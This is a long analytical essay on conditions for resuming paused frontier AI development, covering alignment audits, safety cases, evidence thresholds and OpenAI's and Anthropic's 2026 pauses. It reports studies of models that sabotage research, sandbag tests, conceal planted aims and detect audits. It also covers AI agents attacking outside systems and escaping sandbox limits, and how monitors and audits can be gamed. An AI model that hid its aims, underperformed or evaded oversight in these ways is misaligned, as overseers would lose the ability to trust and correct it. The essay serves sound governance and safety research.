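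The same researchers then built stronger versions. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, no one found a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, and the version flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Paid participants had also failed to break an intermediate version, but experts working outside the bounty programme broke it with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether a system passes therefore depends on who attacks it and what tools they have, so a written condition should specify both.

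This milestone is the closest of the four to something a drafter could use now. But it covers only misuse by outsiders, so a model that pursued its own aims could pass it easily.

### A complete account of a model's features

Chris Olah, Nelson Elhage and others set out a different line of research in 2022 and 2023 that tries to describe what happens inside a model. They hope that a model's computation consists of distinct concepts, called features, and that researchers can list every one. If researchers knew when each feature arises, and if the features together explained the output, they could look for deception in the computation itself instead of waiting for the model to misbehave. Finke suggests a condition that would require researchers to explain the outputs of a model above a set level of capability, using a complete set of features that people can understand. But researchers have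 not agreed on a precise version of that test.

"Exhaustive" is the difficult word. Even if a developer's list explains 99% of a model's activity, the remaining 1% could include a rarely used plan to deceive its operators, and a judge could not dismiss that 1% as noise without understanding it.

Current tools can also give explanations that sound right but are false. A natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal activity in ordinary words, and is trained to produce descriptions from which that activity can be reconstructed. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), true descriptions won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other internal states. They won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against fluent descriptions of the same state with one, two or four claims falsified, where guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore identify the right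 internal state and still mislead an auditor about what that state contains.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims. They also found that every measure improves early in training, but long training can make the autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks. A condition that rewarded only faithful reconstruction might therefore lead developers to train past the point where the tool is most useful to auditors.

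These tools sometimes help. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looked for hidden behaviours in test models. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into candidate features. Across all the models, however, the sparse autoencoder made little difference.

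### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a flaw into a model and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the flaw, a judge can score the second team's answer. A judge cannot do this with an ordinary model whose aims nobody knows.

Auditors do well when the model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary identified only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging its scores across thousands of transcripts obscured that evidence. In a 2025 auditing game, three of four human teams found a hidden objective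 in a model trained to conceal it.

Automated audits have had mixed results. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that an agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. AuditBench is a larger and harder test, with 56 models and 14 behaviours, from flattery to a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. On this test, Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent limited to conversation succeeded in 35.5% of attempts and that the best tool raised this to 58%. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so it might do better with a stronger model.

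The hardest published game concerns sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained two sandbagging models and three harmless ones. The team gave the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly and had accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance.

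In that experiment, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance every time. The training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was not a reliable way to detect sandbagging. Drafters may therefore do better to require this training before every capability test than to require that auditors be able to recognize sandbagging. The models in the experiment had learned to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, so the method might not work on a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons.

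False accusations are also common elsewhere. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor examined an ordinary model with no planted flaw. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly cleared it only 8% of the time, compared with about half the time under two other prompts. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors examined research instead of models, and had to decide from the record of a whole project whether the researcher had sabotaged it.

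The UK institute (AISI) describes tests for signs of misalignment as "still nascent". It considers them much harder than capability tests because evaluators have to find out what a model will do when it has the opportunity, not only what it can do.

### A worked example

Suppose negotiators agree that the limit should stay until "we can tell what a model is aiming at". The harm is that a model with a hidden aim does important work, such as safety research, and sabotages it. Auditors could prevent this by finding the aim before anyone relied on the model. Blind audits supply the observation, and the negotiators choose a pass mark of nine in ten. Their first draft reads:

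> The limit may be raised when auditors have examined ten models with planted aims and correctly identified the aim in at least nine.

A developer could meet this condition without being able to tell what its own model is aiming at.

The easiest way to score well on such a test is to plant aims that are easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours by training models on documents describing them and others by training on examples. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% on the hardest. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on the easiest combination. A developer who chose both the training methods and the tool could therefore come close to the pass mark while reporting only true results.

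The draft also includes no harmless models, so auditors could catch every harmful model by flagging all of them, without penalty. It doesn't limit the number of answers either. AuditBench let its agent name ten possible behaviours and counted a success if any of them was right. If auditors knew that an aim came from a list of 14, ten guesses would include it 71% of the time, even if they never examined the model.

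A developer could also pass by repeating the test. If it has a 20% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and the draft does not require it to report the other four.

The draft's most serious omission is that it tests the auditors but never mentions the model the developer wants to build or release. Auditors could qualify on the ten planted models, find a dangerous aim in the new model and have no power to stop the developer. If the negotiators close that gap by requiring the new model to pass an audit, the developer can keep training it until it passes. That training may teach the model to hide its aim without removing it. In AuditBench, models trained not to confess admitted their behaviours far less often but still displayed them.

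A model may also detect that it is being audited. One of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained was ordered, without authorization, to release another model. It refused, but its written reasoning mentioned that the order might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for real sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have recorded good behaviour.

A repaired condition could look like this, with numbers that are only illustrative:

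1. An independent body prepares the test models, which are as capable as the strongest models below the limit. Some have a planted aim and some have none, and the auditors do not know how many of each there are.
2. The body plants aims by several training methods, teaches some models to conceal them, and includes at least one method that the developer has not seen.
3. The auditors give one answer for each model, with evidence that an outsider can follow. They identify at least 90% of the planted aims and accuse no more than 10% of the harmless models.
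4. The developer registers every attempt in advance and publishes the result. A new attempt requires new test models.
5. The same auditors then examine the developer's own candidate model with the same methods and find no aim on an agreed list of dangerous ones. The developer has not used the audit's tools or results to train that model.
6. The candidate model cannot reliably tell the audit from real use.

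Some of these clauses have precedents in existing research. Taylor and colleagues included harmless decoys and required their auditors to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, no more than 50% confident that any harmless one was, and clear about their evidence. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated work as research assistants at an AI laboratory and examined whether the models could distinguish a test from real deployment, as the sixth clause requires.

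The fifth clause needs an agreed list because "aim" has no settled meaning for a language model. The automated auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* typically reported that harmless models were trying to maximize user engagement, a goal vague enough to attribute to most commercial models. Without a list, a company and its critics could agree on every observation and still disagree about whether the model passed.

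Based on the published results, nobody could meet the revised condition today, at least for models trained to hide their aims. The revised version is more accurate than the first draft but harder to verify, since the parties could dispute each of its six clauses. It would also require governments to give up some sovereignty, because the independent body would need to train models close to the limit, probably using a developer's own weights. The American and Chinese governments might both refuse.

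Better wording cannot remove the weakness that people can plant only the aims they have thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than problems that emerge gradually across a model's whole training. The test models are also below the limit, and stronger models may be better at hiding their aims.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The repaired condition is at best necessary. A condition is necessary if going ahead without meeting it would be unsafe, and sufficient if meeting it makes going ahead safe enough. Failing a necessary condition is reason enough to keep the limit in place, but other objections may remain after developers meet it. Only a sufficient condition, or a list of conditions that are sufficient together, can justify raising the limit automatically.

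*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) reports on a two-day workshop with 20 experts from several countries. Participants broadly agreed that developers need four safeguards before AI does most of their research or can rapidly improve itself to a catastrophic level. The safeguards require developers to understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, detect AI agents that misuse computing power, tell their governments quickly about new catastrophic risks, and secure their software against theft.

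The workshop proposed a minimum set of safeguards. The first is far from testable, because nobody has said how to check whether a company "thoroughly" understands something. The participants were more exact about when the safeguards become urgent. They consider most of a company's research automated once losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than losing half of its engineers and researchers. But they describe these thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action".

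No published list of requirements has been accepted as sufficient. Finke does not recommend any of the candidate milestones as a specific condition and warns that none is enough alone. Combining them would help, but the combination would still have to cover every serious way AI could cause harm. Barnett and Scher believe that many of the technical safety problems are probably still unknown, and that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known ones with confidence. If they are right, nobody can write a complete list yet.

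A second obstacle is that researchers who think alignment is going well would dispute that. Someone who expects visible, correctable failures might accept good audits and strong safeguards, while someone who expects a superintelligence to deceive its auditors would not accept any number of successful audits on weaker models. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the main risks and the best ways to address them, but expects contradictory answers and no clear majority at present. The agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues makes expert consensus on alignment methods one of its end conditions, but leaves open what evidence should produce that consensus.

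Companies already set conditions for releasing each new generation of models, and Finke urges them to develop these into conditions sufficient for an international agreement. That is a much larger commitment, because a release condition covers a model that the company has already built and can test, and can usually withdraw if something goes wrong.

Raising the limit in small steps would make the task easier, because a list would only have to be sufficient for the next step. Someone would still have to judge how closely the next models resembled the ones researchers had already studied.

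## Deciding who judges the evidence and how much is enough

Whoever judges the evidence will often have too little to be sure either way, so a pause needs a rule for uncertain cases. Lawyers call this rule the burden of proof. One side has to prove its case, and if it cannot, the other side wins.

### What each burden does when evidence is thin

A pause can require developers to show that resuming is safe, or require a regulator to show that it is dangerous. The two rules lead to opposite decisions only when the evidence is thin. Suppose a developer tests a new monitor on 300 cases of planted misbehaviour and it catches them all. A monitor that misses one case in 200 would still pass that test 22% of the time, so the result doesn't establish whether the monitor is reliable. The limit then stays in place if the developer bears the burden of proof, and is raised if the regulator does.

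The rule also affects how much evidence people collect. A developer holds the weights, training records and logs, while a regulator mostly sees what the developer hands over. Developers have a reason to run more tests if they must show safety before resuming, but a reason not to look for dangers if they may resume unless someone else finds one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, was concerned that a company might wrongly conclude that a model is not dangerous and release it with inadequate protection. She called for ways to hold companies accountable when that happens.

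Placing the burden of proof on developers also has a drawback, because a developer may have a safe system but no way to show it. The size of the burden depends on the standard they must meet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why they think their systems are "safe enough" to develop or deploy. It equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, which allows some risk to remain.

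Many company policies divide the burden of proof. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. Someone has to establish that the model has the capability before the developer must have the protections in place. People who disagree about whether the danger is near can sign the same commitment, but they may later disagree about whether its condition has been met. In a 2024 set of sketches, Anthropic dealt with this by assuming a model whose developers cannot rule out a catastrophic capability, even though the model may lack it. This standard puts the burden back on the developer from the start.

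### Safety cases

A developer who bears the burden of proof can present its evidence as a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. A developer who cites a test score also has to explain why that score, on that test, supports the claim about safety, so that a reviewer can challenge each step separately.

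*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Inability is the easiest to support with today's tests, but this argument stops working as models improve. Developers then have to rely on controls or on the model's aims, and auditors still struggle to identify aims that a model has learned to conceal.

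On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment.

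The case has to cover three layers of protection. The developer should first make training less likely to produce bad behaviour, for example by fixing tasks that a model can score well on by cheating. The developer should also track how often the model recognizes that it is being tested, and set the rates at which this blocks the run. The automated graders that score the model should not see its written reasoning, because if they do, training could teach the model to leave incriminating thoughts out.

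For the next layer, containment, OpenAI wants developers to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, using versions of the model from the training run itself. It also wants them to keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The last layer is live monitoring that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour.

卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the fullest account of when a training run may start or continue. Once the case for a run is written, another member of the team looks for holes in it and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a high-priority alert goes unacknowledged past a deadline, the run pauses automatically. The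 company should also have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if something new, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case.

OpenAI has thus put the burden on the team that wants to train, and has resolved deadlocks by letting a single objection stop a run. The automatic pause is weaker than it sounds because, as Bu describes it, an employee can prevent it by acknowledging the alert in time, even if nobody has solved the problem. Neither Bu nor The Indian Express mentions an overall level of risk above which a reviewer must use the veto, so two careful reviewers could reach different decisions on the same case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doesn't know whether the guidelines would be enough, but thinks full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice.

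In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI writes that it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the case for continuing to train is mostly an argument from control. That may be reasonable for one run inside one company, but it would not meet a resumption condition that requires progress in alignment. A drafter who accepts "a safety case" as the condition should state which kind of argument is acceptable.

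### How many clean trials a claim needs

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests that the system passed, and simple arithmetic limits what these can show. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of uses. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* clean trials in a row falls to 5%. At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely. Solving for *p* gives about 2.996/*n*, which statisticians round to 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean trials, or 46,000 for 99% confidence. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total to make the same claim with 95% confidence.

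Running this many trials is manageable for short questions, but long tasks take far more machine time. If each trial takes an agent eight hours, 30,000 trials take 240,000 hours, which is 27 years on one machine or ten days on a thousand. Even then, a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 tasks may be too weak. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could have up to 100 failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures are deleted files, but not if they are attacks on other companies' systems.

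The trials also have to be independent. A developer who writes 100 scenarios and rephrases each one 300 times has 30,000 transcripts, but if the model tends to treat all versions of a scenario alike, the evidence is closer to 100 trials and the bound is closer to 3%.

A more serious problem is that the bound applies only to the conditions of the test. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, only the trials it mistakes for real use are informative. If it recognizes 99% of tests, 30,000 clean trials contain only 300 informative ones, and the upper bound on failures in real use rises from 0.01% to 1%. If it recognizes every test, there is no bound, however many trials the developer runs. OpenAI's proposal to block runs in which models recognize tests too often is therefore necessary for the rest of its evidence to be of much use.

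Tests can mislead even when a model is not hiding anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI concluded that tests should match real use in both the mix of tasks and how long the model works on them. Even thousands of ten-minute trials without a failure would have been weak evidence of how the model behaves after ten hours.

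A test also stops being good evidence once a developer trains a model until it passes, as the first draft of the audit condition allowed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* describes the same problem when a company uses its test results to steer training. For the 3/*n* rule to apply, the developer has to fix the number of trials before starting and keep some tests away from the people who train the model.

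### Weighing the two errors

Even a sound estimate of risk does not tell a judge what to do. The judge can make two errors: resuming when it is unsafe, or waiting when it would have been safe to resume. Call the probability that resuming is unsafe *p*, and suppose that the first error costs *R* times as much as the second. If a needless wait costs one unit, resuming has an expected cost of *p* × *R* and waiting has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Resuming is the better choice when

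*p* × *R* < 1 − *p*, or *p* < 1/(1 + *R*).

If resuming too early does 1,000 times as much harm as waiting too long, the judge should allow development to resume only when the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

| Cost of resuming too early, relative to waiting too long | Resume if the chance of being unsafe is below |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |
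| 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |

Setting a burden of proof is a rough way of making the same choice. If a regulator can keep the limit only after showing that danger is more likely than not, it is applying the standard in the first row. That standard suits people who consider the two errors equally bad, and hardly anyone who fears human extinction considers them so.

The rule depends on a probability that a clean test record alone can't determine. A judge might start by giving a system a 50% chance of being safe, a 48% chance of failing once in 1,000 uses, in tests as well as in practice, and a 2% chance of being dangerous but behaving perfectly whenever it is tested. After 10,000 clean trials, the judge can all but rule out the second possibility. But the probability of the third has risen to 2/52, or 3.8%, and more trials of the same kind won't lower it. To get it below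 0.1%, the judge would have needed other evidence to justify starting it below about 0.05%.

At 3.8%, someone who sets the ratio at 10 should resume, and someone who sets it at 1,000 should wait. They agree about every test result and probability, so running another 10,000 trials can't settle their dispute. A person who counts the loss of all future generations may choose a ratio in the millions, while someone with a disease that better AI might help cure may choose a low one, and neither has misunderstood the evidence. If everyone arguing about whether to resume stated a ratio, they could see which disagreements researchers can resolve.

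The formula leaves out at least two things that matter in practice. First, a developer outside the agreement may build the same system anyway, so waiting can carry some of the same risk. Second, the loss from waiting depends on how long it lasts. The loss from another six months is far smaller than the loss from another ten years, so a judge who only ever considers the next six months will nearly always prefer to wait, and could extend a pause 20 times without asking whether ten years was worth it.

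### Comparing the judges

The choice of judge affects both the estimate of *p* and the ratio applied to it.

| Judge | Access to the evidence | Stake in the outcome | Power to keep the limit in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Complete | Profits from resuming | Full, but only over its own work |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Deep, on terms the company accepts | Need the company's cooperation | None unless a contract or law grants it |
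| A government agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Answers to politicians, who may fear falling behind other countries | Legal, within one country |
| An international expert council | Whatever companies and governments share | Members may favor their own countries | Depends on governments accepting its verdict |
| The public | Mostly published summaries | Bears the risk and shares the benefits | Indirect, through elections and laws |

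Companies currently do most of the judging. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a 2025 comparison, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reports to its leadership and a board committee, Anthropic sends high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind uses internal councils. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules".

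Even an honest company could resume too early under this arrangement. Suppose resuming too early would do the world 1,000 times as much harm as waiting needlessly, and the company would bear all the harm from waiting but only a hundredth of the harm from resuming early. For the company, resuming too early would then be only 10 times as bad as waiting needlessly. It would resume at any risk below 9%, while everyone else would want it to wait until the risk was below 0.1%. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, also sees a problem with the companies' culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the companies are not being "nearly careful enough" and that the remedy has to go deeper than specific rules. A company can rule against its own product, as OpenAI did when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.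 But Sam Altman explained that the model would not have been good for users, which means that commercial and safety interests both favored withholding it.

Embedded evaluators can check the company's evidence from the inside. In a pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI, where they could examine internal code and documents and question some of the technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. They found several new vulnerabilities but had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published, three weeks after the company had resumed training (The Straits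 Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On those terms, evaluators can report what they find but cannot decide whether the evidence is sufficient. To give them that decision, an agreement would have to let them withhold approval and publish their reasons.

A government agency could compel disclosure and order a halt, but the US government has so far left the decision to companies. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should work with independent auditors and resume training only if their own senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. The document contains one checkable requirement, that operators confirm monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work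 before restarting agents. Lehane wants Congress to make national safety requirements mandatory, with independent verification. Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

No national agency can bind foreign developers. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* suggest copying aviation, where an international organization maintains common rules and national regulators enforce them. An international expert council could go further and also decide when the limit rises. Finke expects governments to resist that, because they may collectively be more or less cautious than the council and would see its decision as a loss of sovereignty. The council would be imposing its own ratio for the decision rule on them.

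The public has the best claim to choose the ratio, since its members would live with either error, but few of them can assess a safety case. That suggests dividing the work. Developers would write the case, outside evaluators would check the facts and publish their estimate of the risk, and an agency or council would compare that estimate with a threshold that elected governments had set in advance. Governments might still refuse to set one, because setting a threshold of 0.1% would mean publicly admitting that they accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

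### When every expert agrees and is wrong

Dividing the work helps only if the experts' estimate is reliable. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to doubt that it is. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Scientists often settle on a wrong theory first and give it up when observations rule it out. Scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, and they largely rejected Copernicus's alternative. According to the website, they changed their minds only after Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter through his telescope.

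The website argues that, with superintelligence, the evidence against a wrong theory of alignment would be an unfriendly system destroying humanity, which would leave nobody to form a better theory. A hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough to solve the problem, but three hundred years of theory without retries would very likely end in agreement on a wrong answer.

If this is right, better judges are not enough, since even an independent, well-informed and unanimous council could be wrong. The argument is also a problem for people who share the book's fears, because the agreement drafted at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded relies partly on such a consensus to end the halt.

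One reply is that weaker systems provide partial evidence, so researchers need not wait for a single fatal trial. The history of astronomy supports this better than the website suggests. Jupiter's moons showed that not everything circles the Earth, but they were compatible with Tycho Brahe's earlier system, in which the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled a stationary Earth. Astronomers abandoned the Earth-centered view because of many partial observations made over more than a century.

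AI researchers have also made mistakes they could recover from. OpenAI learned from its long-running model's failures that it had been wrong about its safeguards. It paused access and built new tests from the incidents, then found that improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in production.

The reply is weakest where a stronger system differs in kind from the weaker ones. A model may behave well only because it could not get away with seizing power, so its record is weak evidence of how a model that could get away with it would behave. OpenAI's experience also shows that a new ability, in this case working for much longer, can bring failures that earlier tests did not predict. Researchers learned about these failures because the model was too weak to do irreversible damage.

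A drafter can make partial evidence more informative by asking for predictions. Before each increase in the limit, experts would record how they expect the next model to behave, including where it will fail, and the judge would compare their predictions with what happens. This would give several chances to expose a wrong theory while mistakes are still survivable. A council that repeatedly predicted the next step correctly would deserve more trust than one that had only reached agreement, although even a council with a perfect record could be wrong at the step where a model first becomes able to deceive everyone.

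The argument about false consensus therefore sets a minimum for *p*. If a judge thinks a unanimous council that has predicted well would still be wrong about superintelligence 5% of the time, then the risk of acting on its advice is about 5%, even if every member puts it at 0.01%. At that risk, someone whose ratio is 10 could still resume, but someone whose ratio is 1,000 could not.

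## How OpenAI and Anthropic set and ended their pauses in 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026, each company judged for itself when to resume. Both already had written policies about stopping.

### Company frameworks as promises to pause

By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to find and manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

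A complete framework turns an if-then commitment into a conditional pause by specifying how to measure the danger and the protection. For example, it can use a score on a test of hacking skill to measure the danger and a standard for resisting intruders to measure the protection. If a model reaches that score, the company stops developing or deploying it until the protection meets the standard.

Few companies had written anything so definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%, so companies clearly could have made stricter promises.

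Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many wrote "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurement to either word. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its promise.

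These scores cover companies' written policies, which may not match what the companies do, since a company can rewrite a precise policy or stop when it should despite a vague one. California's SB 53 puts some pressure on large developers to follow their own frameworks by allowing fines of up to $1 million for violations, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for that law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A fine might therefore depend on a different document from the one the company presents as its policy.

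Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The 34% score applies to the earlier version.

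Inadequate safeguards used to be enough to stop development, but under the new rule the company must also be well ahead of its competitors. A serious argument for this is that if one company stops in a close race, a less careful rival may take the lead, with little gain in safety. But if every company adopts the same rule, none has to pause while the race is close, even if all of them consider their safeguards inadequate. Two months before the change, Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together.

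### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI slowed its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. It announced the slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company stopped several activities, each with its own rule for restarting, though news reports described a two-week pause.

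Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided on the remaining workloads one by one. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many Astra workloads stayed on hold after that. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

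The Astra workloads had the clearest resumption condition. Each could restart once engineers had moved it to an environment that met a new security standard. The standard required stronger isolation of untrusted code and controls to prevent one compromised service from opening a path to the internet or other internal networks. Engineers can test both requirements, at least against known attacks. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first, so the research that the pause was meant to help resumed first.

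OpenAI published no condition in advance for ending the two-week halt, and it disclosed the halt only after it was over. For the largest run, it said that before going ahead, staff would use smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". This order is sensible because small runs can expose a problem with less compute than a large one. But OpenAI did not say how much evidence it needed, and strictly speaking any new favorable result would count as more evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the run on 28 August.

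Most of the work that OpenAI described was security engineering and monitoring. In the new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning in more detail. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

The system also includes a small conditional pause. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. This rule is stricter than the one in OpenAI's later training guidelines, which, as Bu Shuqing described it, triggers an automatic pause only if nobody acknowledges the alert in time.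 However, staff have to carry out the stricter rule themselves, and they might hesitate to stop an expensive run.

On alignment, the company listed techniques it was now applying at more stages of training, such as rewarding models for honesty about their actions and discouraging them from exploiting badly designed tasks. It promised to share more about the results later. The August announcement therefore described what OpenAI had built to contain its models, but gave much less evidence about whether the models had become more trustworthy.

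OpenAI itself made every decision to stop and restart. Sam Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety, and SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes him as adding, "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress." OpenAI later presented the pause as fulfilling a commitment to slow or stop whenever going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk". Stelling and colleagues had criticized this kind of wording because nobody outside the company can tell when a risk becomes unacceptable. Even so, OpenAI acted on the commitment at considerable sacrifice, although the wording did not strictly require it to.

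OpenAI brought in two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved during the July attack (OpenAI, 2026). Their findings could inform the decision to resume, but OpenAI had not asked them to approve it.

### The 11-day halt in September

OpenAI halted its frontier work again when one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the pause to 2 September, but OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), dates it to 20 September. OpenAI published a longer post the same day, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that work resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which also puts the start at 20 September, so NDTV probably left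 the zero off "20".

This time OpenAI announced the halt while it was still in effect. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This condition for resuming depends on the company's confidence and doesn't specify what observations would justify that confidence.

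OpenAI had already cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training and given them a stored copy of the web to practise on. During the halt, it used teams of AI agents, running on its strongest cybersecurity models, to look for weaknesses in that arrangement. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting training.

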